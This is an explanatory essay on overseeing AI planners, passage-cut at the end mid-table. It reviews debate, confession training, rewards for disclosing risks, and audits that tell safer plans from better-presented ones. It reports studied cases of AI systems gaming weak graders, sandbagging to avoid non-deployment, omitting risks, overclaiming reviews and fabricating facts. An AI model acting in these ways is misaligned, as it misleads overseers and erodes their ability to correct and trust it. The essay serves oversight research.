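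In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to solve another problem that complicated plans raise. In a debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and one of them can break its case into many smaller claims. A dishonest debater may choose claims so difficult that its opponent knows there is an error somewhere but can't find it. In the hospital, the planner might divide "this migration is safe" into a hundred technical claims. The critic then can't point to the false one, and the judge sides with the planner.

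Brown-Cohen and colleagues shift the burden of finding an error from the critic to the planner. The critic gives each claim a probability of being true, and the planner wins only by showing that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If neither can find a flaw, the planner loses. They prove that an honest critic can win on average against a dishonest planner without using much more computation than the planner. The result is theoretical and assumes idealised debaters, and the paper reports no experiments with trained models.

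The drawback of this protection is that an honest planner is sure of winning only if its case is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose a plan is safe only if 20 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a 99% chance of being true, the plan has an 82% chance of being safe. If each has a 95% chance, the plan's chance of being safe falls to 36%. Few overseers could reliably tell 99% from 95%, so the planner would lose even if the higher figure were right.

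Suppose that every claim has an independent fallback with the same chance of holding, so that a step fails only if both the claim and its fallback fail. The plan's chance of being safe becomes 99.8% in one case and 95% in the other, and the overseer no longer needs to know which case applies. Fallbacks such as a tested rollback make a plan easier to defend as well as safer, so a planner in this kind of debate has a reason to add them.

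The hospital probably loses little by ruling out delicate plans, since it would choose a slower migration that its staff can check over a faster one that depends on 20 things going right. The loss is much greater when a problem has only delicate solutions, because an overseer who insists on checkable plans may then be left without a solution.

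## Can a planner be rewarded for disclosing the risks of its own plan?

The hospital's planner has read the maintenance log and the head of IT hasn't, so even a clear proposal can leave out the untested rollback. Developers could train the planner to include it by rewarding risk disclosure, a planner's statement of what could go wrong with its own plan. The closest method anyone has tested is OpenAI's training of language models to write confessions. A confession is a second output in which a model reports how it fell short in the first, and it is rewarded only for honesty.

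### Two outputs and two rewards

In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model answers the user as usual. The developer then uses a system message, an instruction separate from the user's, to request a report on that answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

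A model's answer is rewarded for many things, including correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. A separate reward model scores its confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the account of uncertainties full. The confession's score never changes the answer's reward, so a model that cheated on a test and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where people can turn themselves in and keep what they gained.

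According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, the researchers asked for confessions in a quarter of the training episodes. In those episodes they rewarded the model only for the confession, not for the task it reported on.

The reward model scores the evidence offered by the model being trained, so it doesn't need to know in advance whether the answer broke a rule. OpenAI can therefore ask for confessions on ordinary training tasks as well as on ones built to test honesty. If developers already knew about a violation, they could penalise it directly.

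### Why admitting a fault may earn more than denying it

The reward model for confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be the easier way to a high score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more. Suppose also that denying the cheating in its confession fools the reward model half the time. The model can instead admit the trick and show how it worked, which earns more than denying it if the reward model accepts the admission more than half the time.

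Honesty therefore earns more reward than lying when an honest report is verified more often than a lie succeeds. Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this condition to hold. A model that cheated deliberately can point to the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

The condition is harder to meet when the planner lies by omission. Suppose the planner confesses that the schedule is tight but doesn't mention the rollback. A judge who hasn't read the log would probably give that confession full marks. If such omissions succeed 99% of the time, an honest report earns more only if it convinces the judge more than 99% of the time. If developers planted known risks in the training documents, the judge could mark some omissions as wrong, but only for the kinds of risk that developers thought to plant.

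*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that an agent rewarded for true answers does best by saying what it believes is most likely. It adds that evaluators who are sometimes wrong may accidentally reward dishonesty. For example, if the head of IT wrongly believes that staff tested the rollback last spring, an honest planner will be rewarded less for saying they didn't.

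### What the experiments found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it in situations designed to make it cheat, invent facts or break instructions. Averaged across these tests, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it behaved well, so if it had misbehaved in half the cases, about 9% of its misbehaviour would have gone unreported.

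The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answers, but few obvious reasons to lie in its confessions. The low figure may therefore reflect thorough reporting as much as honesty under pressure.

A second experiment comes closer to the planner's situation, because OpenAI used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. One task asked for a letter from a chef in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. But the confessions improved under the same judge until the model admitted nearly every failure.

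Even a weak judge can count the words in one sentence once the confession has identified it. The judge can also check the untested rollback if the planner quotes the log entry and the judge can open the log. The judge has much less to check when a risk depends on experience, such as whether tired technicians will make mistakes on Sunday night.

Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after an improved version of the training. On most tests, the trained model more often gave its misbehaviour as the reason it had failed a goal. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or performing badly on purpose, in which the model had read that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, the model more often admitted to wrong answers without explaining that it had given them to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these confessions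 as borderline cases.

A hospital could accept that gap, since the head of IT mainly needs to know that the rollback is untested, and the planner's reason for leaving that out matters less. The developers also need the reason, because it may show that training has taught the planner to avoid rejection.

When a confession failed, it was usually because the model was sincerely confused. The instructions were ambiguous, or it hadn't noticed its mistake. A planner that mistakes the log for the record of a successful test won't report a failure, however strongly its training rewards honesty. Barak and colleagues also expect a model to answer developers' questions honestly, but not necessarily to volunteer what developers didn't know to ask about.

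Other researchers have taught models to admit things by showing them examples. In *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026), models trained to report their own lies also revealed hidden objectives when questioned. The questioning detected those objectives with a score of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for an untrained model. Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) found that, as a side effect, the trained model makes more factual mistakes. This may be partly because the model lies in half of its first answers in the training conversations.

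### Reporting a risk before the decision

A confession comes after the reward for the answer is settled, and OpenAI presents it as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it. But the hospital needs the planner's warning before the technicians start on Friday evening, while the head of IT can still refuse the plan. A warning at that point is useful because it can change the decision, which also means the planner can lose approval by giving it.

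Some evidence suggests that evaluators penalise candour. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on answers with and without expressions of uncertainty. Every model preferred a wrong answer stated directly to one stated with doubt. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers' correction method reduced the bias in every model, but a planner trained on an uncorrected reward model would lose points for writing "we don't know whether the rollback works".

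Agents rarely volunteer such warnings. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that can confirm harmful steps while operating a computer for someone. In one version of the test, 83% to 100% of the harmful confirmations, depending on the model, came without any message naming the risk.

Asking directly helps, but how the question is framed matters. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared language models' predictions about their own behaviour with what they actually did. When asked what they would do in a described situation, models gave answers that had almost no correlation with their behaviour (0.04) and understated harmful behaviour. Most of the understatement disappeared when the question was about models in general. The planner may report the untested rollback more accurately than it predicts its own conduct, because the rollback is a fact about the hospital. Still, the head of IT might get a franker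 answer by asking what could go wrong with a plan like this one than by asking the planner what is wrong with its own.

A small change to the instructions can also help, even without changing the reward. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents invented a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. Adding one sentence that named a way to report the failure cut this to about a tenth of that rate. A "not known" option on the hospital's form might have a similar effect, but it would not remove the reward for leaving a risk out.

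### Keeping the score apart from the warning

One remedy is to copy the order used in confession training. On Thursday morning the head of IT scores the migration plan, and that score becomes the planner's reward. The planner then lists the risks and earns a separate reward for honesty. That afternoon the head of IT reads the list and decides whether the move goes ahead. Since the decision affects neither reward, the planner loses no reward by mentioning the rollback.

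The drawback is that a plan with a hidden fault earns the same score as a sound one. Training would then reward the planner for disclosing the untested rollback, but not for proposing a plan that tests it. If the developers lowered the plan's score after reading the list, the planner would again lose by disclosing. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may stop working if developers use them to train bad behaviour away, because such training favours both models that behave well and models that hide their bad behaviour.

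The developers could instead use the disclosures to improve the checklist. If several planners report untested rollbacks, the developers could require every future proposal to state the date of the last rollback test. A plan with an untested rollback would then lose points whether or not the planner disclosed the problem. Under MONA, a planner would have no reason to withhold a warning to keep future checklists short.

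Another remedy is to show the list of risks to someone other than the person who scores the plan. The head of IT scores the proposal without seeing the list, while a patient safety officer reads the list and can stop the move. The planner can then submit the plan and the list together, which saves time, but the separation fails if the officer tells the head of IT about the list before the plan is scored.

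OpenAI divides the work in a similar way when its coding agents ask to do something outside their permitted workspace. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that decides on each request. The working agent's training favours finishing the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. In one illustrative sample of 720 requests, the reviewer refused seven. It also refused 90.3% of constructed cases in which an agent had gone too far in pursuit of its task.

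Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model can write a harmless-looking request. A patient safety officer who receives no warning about the rollback has the same problem. Both remedies stop training from penalizing disclosure, but they add little reward for it. Disclosure would still work against a planner whose goal had become getting its plans carried out, because the reader of the list can stop the plan.

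### Giving credit for a disclosed risk

The developers could instead increase the planner's reward for each real risk it discloses. *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* proposes something similar for models that find a way to cheat on a training task. A model that reported the cheat without exploiting it would score perhaps 110%, more than it would for passing the test. To prove that the cheat works, the model would submit two nearly identical wrong answers, and only the one that used the cheat would pass.

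To discourage false reports, developers would include some tasks they believe are secure, where a reported weakness would arouse suspicion. They would also include tasks with a known weakness and severely penalize a model that exploited it without reporting it. The scheme was untested when it was proposed. Older related ideas include competition authorities' leniency towards the first cartel member to confess, and scoring rules that reward forecasters most for stating their true beliefs.

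The size of the credit matters a lot. Suppose the planner gets a reward of 1 for approval, and a clean plan has an 80% chance of being approved. A plan with a real risk has the same chance if the planner hides the risk, because the overseer can't tell it from a clean plan, but only a 50% chance if the planner discloses it. Checks catch 10% of hidden risks, and the penalty for being caught is 1. The overseer confirms 90% of real disclosed risks and gives the planner a credit c for each one it confirms.

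Hiding the risk is then worth 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7, and disclosing it is worth 0.5 + 0.9c. Disclosure earns more if c is above 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

But the planner can also choose which plan to write. A clean plan is worth 0.8, so once c passes 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, the planner earns more by writing a risky plan and disclosing the risk. In the hospital example, it would earn more by leaving out the Friday rollback test and disclosing that the rollback is untested.

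An even larger credit rewards the planner for inventing risks. Suppose that adding a false risk to a clean plan lowers its chance of approval from 80% to 75%, and that the overseer mistakenly confirms 10% of false risks. If c is the credit for a confirmed risk, the planner's expected reward is then 0.75 + 0.1c, which exceeds 0.8 when c is above 0.5.

| Credit for a confirmed risk | Hiding a real risk | Disclosing a real risk | Clean plan | Clean plan with an invented risk |
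|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The planner prefers a clean plan to one with a disclosed risk, and a disclosed risk to a hidden one, only when the credit for disclosure is between 0.22 and 0.33.

### How easily the right credit moves

A credit for disclosure can make disclosing a risk better than hiding it, while keeping a clean plan better than either, only because the checks sometimes catch hidden risks. A clean plan is worth 0.1 more than a plan with a hidden risk, which is the expected penalty for being caught. With a credit of 0.25, disclosure beats hiding by 0.025 and a clean plan beats disclosure by 0.075. A larger credit strengthens the reason to disclose and weakens the reason to write a safe plan by the same amount.

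| Change to the example | Disclosing beats hiding above | A disclosed risk beats a clean plan above | Invented risks pay above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Checks catch no hidden risks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Checks catch 20% of hidden risks | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| A disclosed risk leaves a 20% chance of approval | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The overseer confirms only half of real risks | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
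| The overseer confirms 30% of invented risks | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

A stricter approval standard can remove the range. If the head of IT approves only 20% of plans with an admitted risk, the credit has to exceed 0.56 before the planner gets more reward for disclosing a risk than for hiding it, and at that level it also gains by inventing risks. The last row has the same problem, but there the cause is that the overseer is too easily convinced. Checking more often is the most dependable way to widen the range. If the checks catch 30% of hidden risks, the planner gets as much reward for disclosing as for hiding, even without any credit.

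Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real planner. Work on related kinds of checking suggests that the example's figures for confirming risks are reasonable where a machine can do the checking and optimistic elsewhere. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's computer commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. If a planner reported that one of its commands would fail, this program could confirm the report about as reliably as the example assumes.

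Judging whether someone is honest may be harder. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) asked language models to decide from a verified record whether a source of rewards was reporting truthfully. The three large models reliably lowered their trust in the source when a check failed, but didn't reliably raise it when a check passed. An overseer with the same bias would fail to credit some honest planners, as in the row where it confirms only half of real risks.

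Records of a planner's work make its disclosures easier to check. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that coding agents wrote about their work and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Their detector, which compared each report with the agent's records, scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. Records make it easy to check a planner's claim that it read the log, but they can only partly support its claim that a rollback might fail, because that hasn't happened.

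Yang and colleagues also point out that an agent can report unfinished work accurately and misreport successful work. This is a good reason to score the disclosure and the plan separately, even when the overseer reads both before deciding.

Instead of choosing a fixed credit, the developers could set it equal to the approval that the planner loses by disclosing a risk. The head of IT would score the plan with and without the list of risks, and the planner would get the difference back if the risk turned out to be real. In the example, the difference is 0.3, so disclosure is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.77, between hiding at 0.7 and a clean plan at 0.8. A plan with an invented risk that lowered its score by 0.05 would be worth 0.755, less than the same plan without it. The matched credit would still work under the stricter standard in the table, where disclosure would be worth 0.74. It fails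 if the overseer confirms only half of real risks, because disclosure is then worth 0.65. These figures are only calculations, and nobody has trained a planner this way.

### Starting while the planner still discloses

A reward for disclosure can only reinforce disclosures that the planner makes. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied small language models that had learned to admit when they failed at an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained the models further, rewarding only correct solutions. Across 20 repeats of the same training with different random choices, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

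The training was designed so that admissions neither raised nor lowered the models' scores, so how often the models kept making them depended on small chance differences in training. A planner's candour may vary in the same way if developers leave it out of the reward. In related experiments on programming tasks, direct rewards could restore the admissions while the model still made them occasionally, but not once it had stopped making them. The hospital's developers should therefore start rewarding disclosure early, or first show the planner examples of proposals that disclose a risk.

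Feng and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour on puzzles it failed. This halved the variation in admissions between runs, though the model solved slightly fewer puzzles. Some other model families showed much less variation even without the penalty.

### Padding a proposal with trivial risks

Confirming that a risk is real doesn't stop a planner from listing dozens of real but unimportant ones. Suppose the proposal mentions that a technician might arrive late, and this lowers the chance of approval by 0.02. If the risk has a 90% chance of being confirmed, any credit above about 0.022 means that mentioning it raises the planner's expected reward. At a credit of 0.25, each trivial risk adds about 0.2 to that reward, so five of them add about as much as approval does.

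Every risk the planner discloses takes up some of the head of IT's attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers handle permission requests from AI assistants, cites a figure that users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 93% of such prompts. One participant described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of these, the users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell them what the action would do. The head of IT could likewise miss a rollback warning among forty trivial ones, and the planner would still be rewarded for disclosing it.

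Rewarding only the most serious confirmed risk in each proposal would leave the forty trivial ones unrewarded, but the overseer would then have to rank risks by how much they matter, which is harder than confirming that they exist. If the credit for disclosing a risk instead matches the approval the planner loses by disclosing it, trivial risks earn hardly any credit because they hardly change the score. This method relies on the head of IT noticing how serious the rollback is once the planner has mentioned it.

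The overseer can also require each entry to say how the problem would be detected. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that plans include the heading "What could go wrong and the detection for each", and calls risks without a means of detection "a list of worries, not a control". For the rollback, the planner would have to add that staff can detect the problem by running the rollback on a copy of the database on Friday afternoon. A vague entry such as "data loss is always possible" has no equally specific test, so it is easier to reject.

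### Planners that don't look for risks

A planner can also avoid deciding whether to disclose a fault by not opening the log. If the penalty applies only to risks the planner knew about, a plan with an unnoticed fault is worth 0.8 in the example, the same as a clean plan. Disclosing the fault is worth less than 0.8 if the credit for disclosure is below 0.33, so the planner then gets a higher reward by not looking.

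Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested whether models choose to inspect safety evidence before deciding whether to launch a system, such as one for healthcare or fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and OpenAI's o3 in 48%. All four are older than the current best models.

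In a smaller set of cases, every model always inspected when doing so lost no points and carried no duties, but the rates fell to between 18% and 72% when inspecting meant losing 60 points. A duty to fix whatever they found deterred models less than the chance of losing the launch. With that duty in place and no points at stake, o3 inspected in 40% of runs when inspecting could lead to a delay or cancellation, and in 86% when the threat of cancellation was removed.

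Tafveez found no sign in the models' explanations that they were deliberately avoiding knowledge. The models mostly weighed expected gains and losses, which is enough to make a planner avoid a log that could only lower its score. Agents also claim to have read material they haven't. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of incomplete runs ended in a report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

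The hospital can close this loophole by listing the documents the planner must read and applying the same penalty for an undisclosed risk in them whether the planner hid it or never opened the file. Otherwise the planner gets 0.1 more reward, on average, by not reading the maintenance log than by reading it and saying nothing.

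## How can an overseer tell safer plans from better-presented ones?

Suppose the head of IT approved 60% of the planner's proposals in January and 80% in June. The planner may have learned to write safer plans or just plans that the head of IT likes to read, or the head of IT may have started reading less carefully. Any of these could produce the same rise in approvals, so the hospital needs evidence from outside the ordinary approval process, and five tests can provide some.

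### Rewriting the same plan

An overseer can change a proposal's style, keep its content the same, and see how much the score changes. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 504 papers submitted to an AI conference. A language model wrote a confident and a cautious version of each paper without changing the findings. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges, such as "appears", per thousand words, and the confident ones had 0.8. Six AI reviewers then scored every version separately.

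All six reviewers gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, 1.3 to 7 times as often. The most affected reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the cautious version of 2.8%. Whether the English sounded native made little difference. Scores also varied when a reviewer read the same paper again, typically by 0.5 to 1.2 points out of ten. The hospital should therefore first score some unchanged proposals several times to measure this noise.

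In a follow-up test, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three reviewers' scores, while removing words that stress certainty clearly affected only one reviewer's. An overseer like these would reward a planner mainly for deleting its doubts. But some doubts are part of the content, since "the rollback should work" and "the rollback works" are different claims. An automatic check also found that the cautious rewrites matched the original facts slightly less well than the confident ones. The hospital's rewriter should leave dates, figures and stated doubts unchanged.

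People respond to presentation too. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants without AI experience switched to a wrong AI suggestion 73.3% of the time when it came with a written explanation. Participants with AI experience switched 36.9% of the time with a written explanation and 59.0% with a bar chart. Because people differ this much, the hospital has to test how its own overseer responds to presentation.

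A planner may not exploit an overseer's bias toward style, even if the bias exists. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested for exploitation by removing one feature at a time from a trained model's answers and scoring them again. They compared the scores with those of a better evaluator to find how much of the gain was undeserved. With one reward model, formatting accounted for none of the undeserved gain after 100 training steps and 35% after 600. With another, it never accounted for more than 4%.

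The hospital could similarly put the January and June proposals into the same plain format and have the head of IT score them again. If June's advantage disappears, it came from presentation. This test can't find omissions, though, because every version of the proposal leaves out the untested rollback.

### Planting a known flaw

The hospital can test whether the overseer notices omissions by creating some. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing some passages and deleting others. The best AI reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One of these deletions removed a statement that the authors had reported every measure they took.

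Detection rates vary too much for the hospital to rely on rates measured elsewhere. The best reviewer in *ProReviewer* (2026) caught 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three strong systems caught 57% to 73% of subtle errors, while the weakest missed nearly all errors, including blatant ones.

Reviewers do much better when they can examine a system directly. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor sent queries to medical prediction models and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A simple script with a list of established risk factors found every flaw. At the hospital, an engineer or a script could similarly look up the last rollback test instead of relying on what the proposal claims about it.

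The hospital also has to count false alarms, because an overseer could catch every flaw by rejecting every plan. Litvak didn't measure them, but the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, up to 704 on the ten papers. Mixing in sound plans would show how many the head of IT wrongly rejects.

### Tracking a score that training never uses

An overseer can also check whether rising approval reflects real improvement by comparing it with a better but more expensive measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model to define the true score. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller "proxy" models on those labels, and then trained language models to score well with a proxy. The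 proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

Gao and colleagues found that, under reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the original model, α reflects how quickly the true score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly it then bends down. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, and the improvement is gone by the time d reaches 7.4.

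If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the true score would keep rising, as it does in the bell-curve model of choosing among existing plans. Its fall means that either the errors are less well behaved or training has changed the relationship between the two scores. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, led to higher true scores. A larger language model benefited less from training against the proxy but didn't exploit it more.

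The same curve appears in newer kinds of training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical questions with a cheap AI judge. Every 20 steps, a judge that cost 20 times as much graded the model on a separate test. The expensive judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. A constant bias in a judge can't produce this pattern, because it would shift that judge's whole curve up or down. Errors that change as the model changes could, so Yang and colleagues also checked which criteria the cheap judge wrongly credited.

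Leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the grading criteria at each training step reduced the fall in the expensive judge's score. On science questions, the score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak instead of 21.5. Because it still fell, developers would need the expensive judge's scores to decide when to stop training.

Approval can be misleading even when the true score doesn't fall. In the experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, the better evaluator's scores levelled off, and 41% to 66% of the gain in the training score was undeserved. How the models earned this undeserved gain depended on the reward model. One gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and companies, in 97% to 100% of tests. Another gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and models trained on it often explained how to look up the answer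 instead of answering the question.

Answers can look better while becoming less accurate. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points during training, while its answers became longer and gained more citations and legal jargon.

### Following up approved plans

An overseer can also wait to see what approved plans lead to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that overseers judge plans poorly when they have to predict the results, because their predictions depend partly on what the AI has told them. An AI can therefore earn a high rating by making overseers too optimistic.

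Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' details. In the ordinary version of the training, an AI judge playing the shopper rated each conversation as soon as it ended. Satisfaction rose during training, but the shoppers' real benefit fell below zero. When no television on offer had the 8K screen a shopper wanted, the chatbot claimed that two did.

In the other version, a simulated shopper decided what to buy, a language model simulated the result, and the judge gave its rating only after seeing whether the product met the shopper's needs. The chatbot's claims were not an input to the simulation, so exaggerating them could not improve the simulated result. This holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said.

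The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots and rate it twice, before and after learning whether the product was suitable. They scored the real benefit as −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
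| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the result. A hospital that looked only at its approval scores could not have told them apart either.

This is a strong argument for showing overseers the consequences, but MONA argues against using them in training. In its loan experiment, basing approval on a simulated later decision brought the hidden signalling back. The two results can be consistent, because Liang and colleagues' chatbot only gave advice in one short conversation and had no later step to prepare for. The hospital's planner, however, may write the checklist on Tuesday and the plan on Thursday. If it were rewarded for Tuesday's checklist when the simulated weekend went smoothly, it could learn to write a checklist that lets a fragile plan through.

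Ordinary results are also weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose the copying fails on one weekend in fifty. Twenty approved moves would then all go smoothly 67% of the time, whether or not their rollbacks worked. The hospital would need about 150 moves to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It would learn much more by testing the rollbacks from a random sample of approved plans on a copy of the database.

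### Why an audit loses value as a reward

The hospital can use these results to check the planner without rewarding it for them. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, shows why this matters with an example. Suppose one planner in ten is safe, and a test passes 90% of safe planners and 10% of unsafe ones. If developers train 100 planners and discard those that fail, 9 safe and 9 unsafe ones remain, so half of the remaining planners are safe.

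If the developers then add the test to the reward, and an unsafe planner needs only a small change to pass, training will make that change. Nearly every planner will pass, but still only one in ten will be safe. The post compares two people who want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers and asks them to translate a phrase. The other puts up a poster announcing which phrase will win the money, and the first passer-by looks up the translation.

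Discarding planners that fail a safety test is wasteful, since only 18 in 100 pass. It also works only if some planners are safe and the test distinguishes them well from unsafe ones. If one planner in a hundred is safe and safe planners are only twice as likely to pass as unsafe ones, about 2% of those that pass are safe. One commenter added that training methods may all fail together, in which case trying another one doesn't help. Developers can also gradually make a test less reliable by using its last result to choose each new training method.

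*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, points out that ordinary training rewards already contain many rough signs of good behaviour. Some signs are better used in training and others held back from it. Wang, Du and colleagues found that audits can improve training. In each audit, they replaced a randomly chosen answer's reward with the better evaluator's score, minus a penalty for undeserved credit. With the average penalty held constant, auditing 20% of answers worked better than auditing 2%, and rare, heavy penalties were hardly better than no audits.

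They also tried a predictable rule that audited an answer only when the gap between two reward models' scores exceeded a limit. A small excess of answers then appeared just below that limit, an early sign that models can learn to avoid such a rule. The hospital could therefore let some random checks affect the planner's reward, but it needs a separate set that never affects the reward, because only those can show whether the planner has improved beyond what it was trained to pass.

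### Counting disclosed risks

The follow-up shows which risks a plan contained, and the hospital can then count how many of them the proposal mentioned. The count should leave out risks that the planner has already fixed.

The hospital has to repeat the count after every round of training, because a planner that still writes good plans may have stopped disclosing their risks. Feng and colleagues also trained a model several times with the same data and random choices, changing only how the computer divided up the arithmetic. Tiny rounding differences made the share of failures the model admitted range from 19% to 85%, while the share of puzzles it solved stayed between 33% and 46%.

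Somebody also has to read the proposals, because automatic detectors can miss admissions. In Feng and colleagues' test of a larger model, a detector found admissions in 6% to 63% of failures, depending on the training run, while a calibration against human-style reading put the range at 17% to 100%. A detector can also be too generous if it counts true but misleading statements as admissions. For example, "The plan includes a full rollback" should not count as disclosing that nobody has tested the rollback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that in a shopping test, training on human feedback increased true but misleading statements by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%, while satisfaction rose.

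### When the overseer stops looking

Telling safer plans from better-presented ones is harder when the overseer is tired. Mitchell and colleagues described a loop in which training on a tired overseer's approvals produces plans that are easier to skim. Nobody has measured the whole loop, but there are now figures for how often people approve without looking closely.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to carry out individual actions. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which it secretly replaced one request with a dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check,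 which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that the same agent proposed, which suggests that people read plans more carefully than single requests but doesn't show that they reject the right ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40.3% and 66.8% of the requests in which an agent overstepped its task, depending on how the permissions worked.

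*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers five hundred actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five, because the person stops paying attention. Reviewers also agreed only moderately about which of 125 actions were risky. The hospital should therefore have two people score some proposals independently before attributing a change in scores to the planner.

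Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for overseers who stop asking questions when the stakes rise. They also propose checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start changing their behavior to do well on the measures.

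### The tests in the hospital

The hospital could run all five tests on the planner every month, using people who don't benefit from its approval.

| Test | What the hospital does | Result that counts as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Puts January's and June's proposals into the same plain format, and has the head of IT score them again | June's advantage shrinks to the normal difference between repeated scores |
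| Planted flaws | Removes the rollback test from some sound plans and adds a false test date to others, then withdraws them all before anyone acts on them | The head of IT catches a smaller share than before, or catches false dates but not missing tests |
| Reserved score | Has a database engineer with access to every record grade a random sample, and keeps the grades out of training | Approval rises while the engineer's grades level off or fall |
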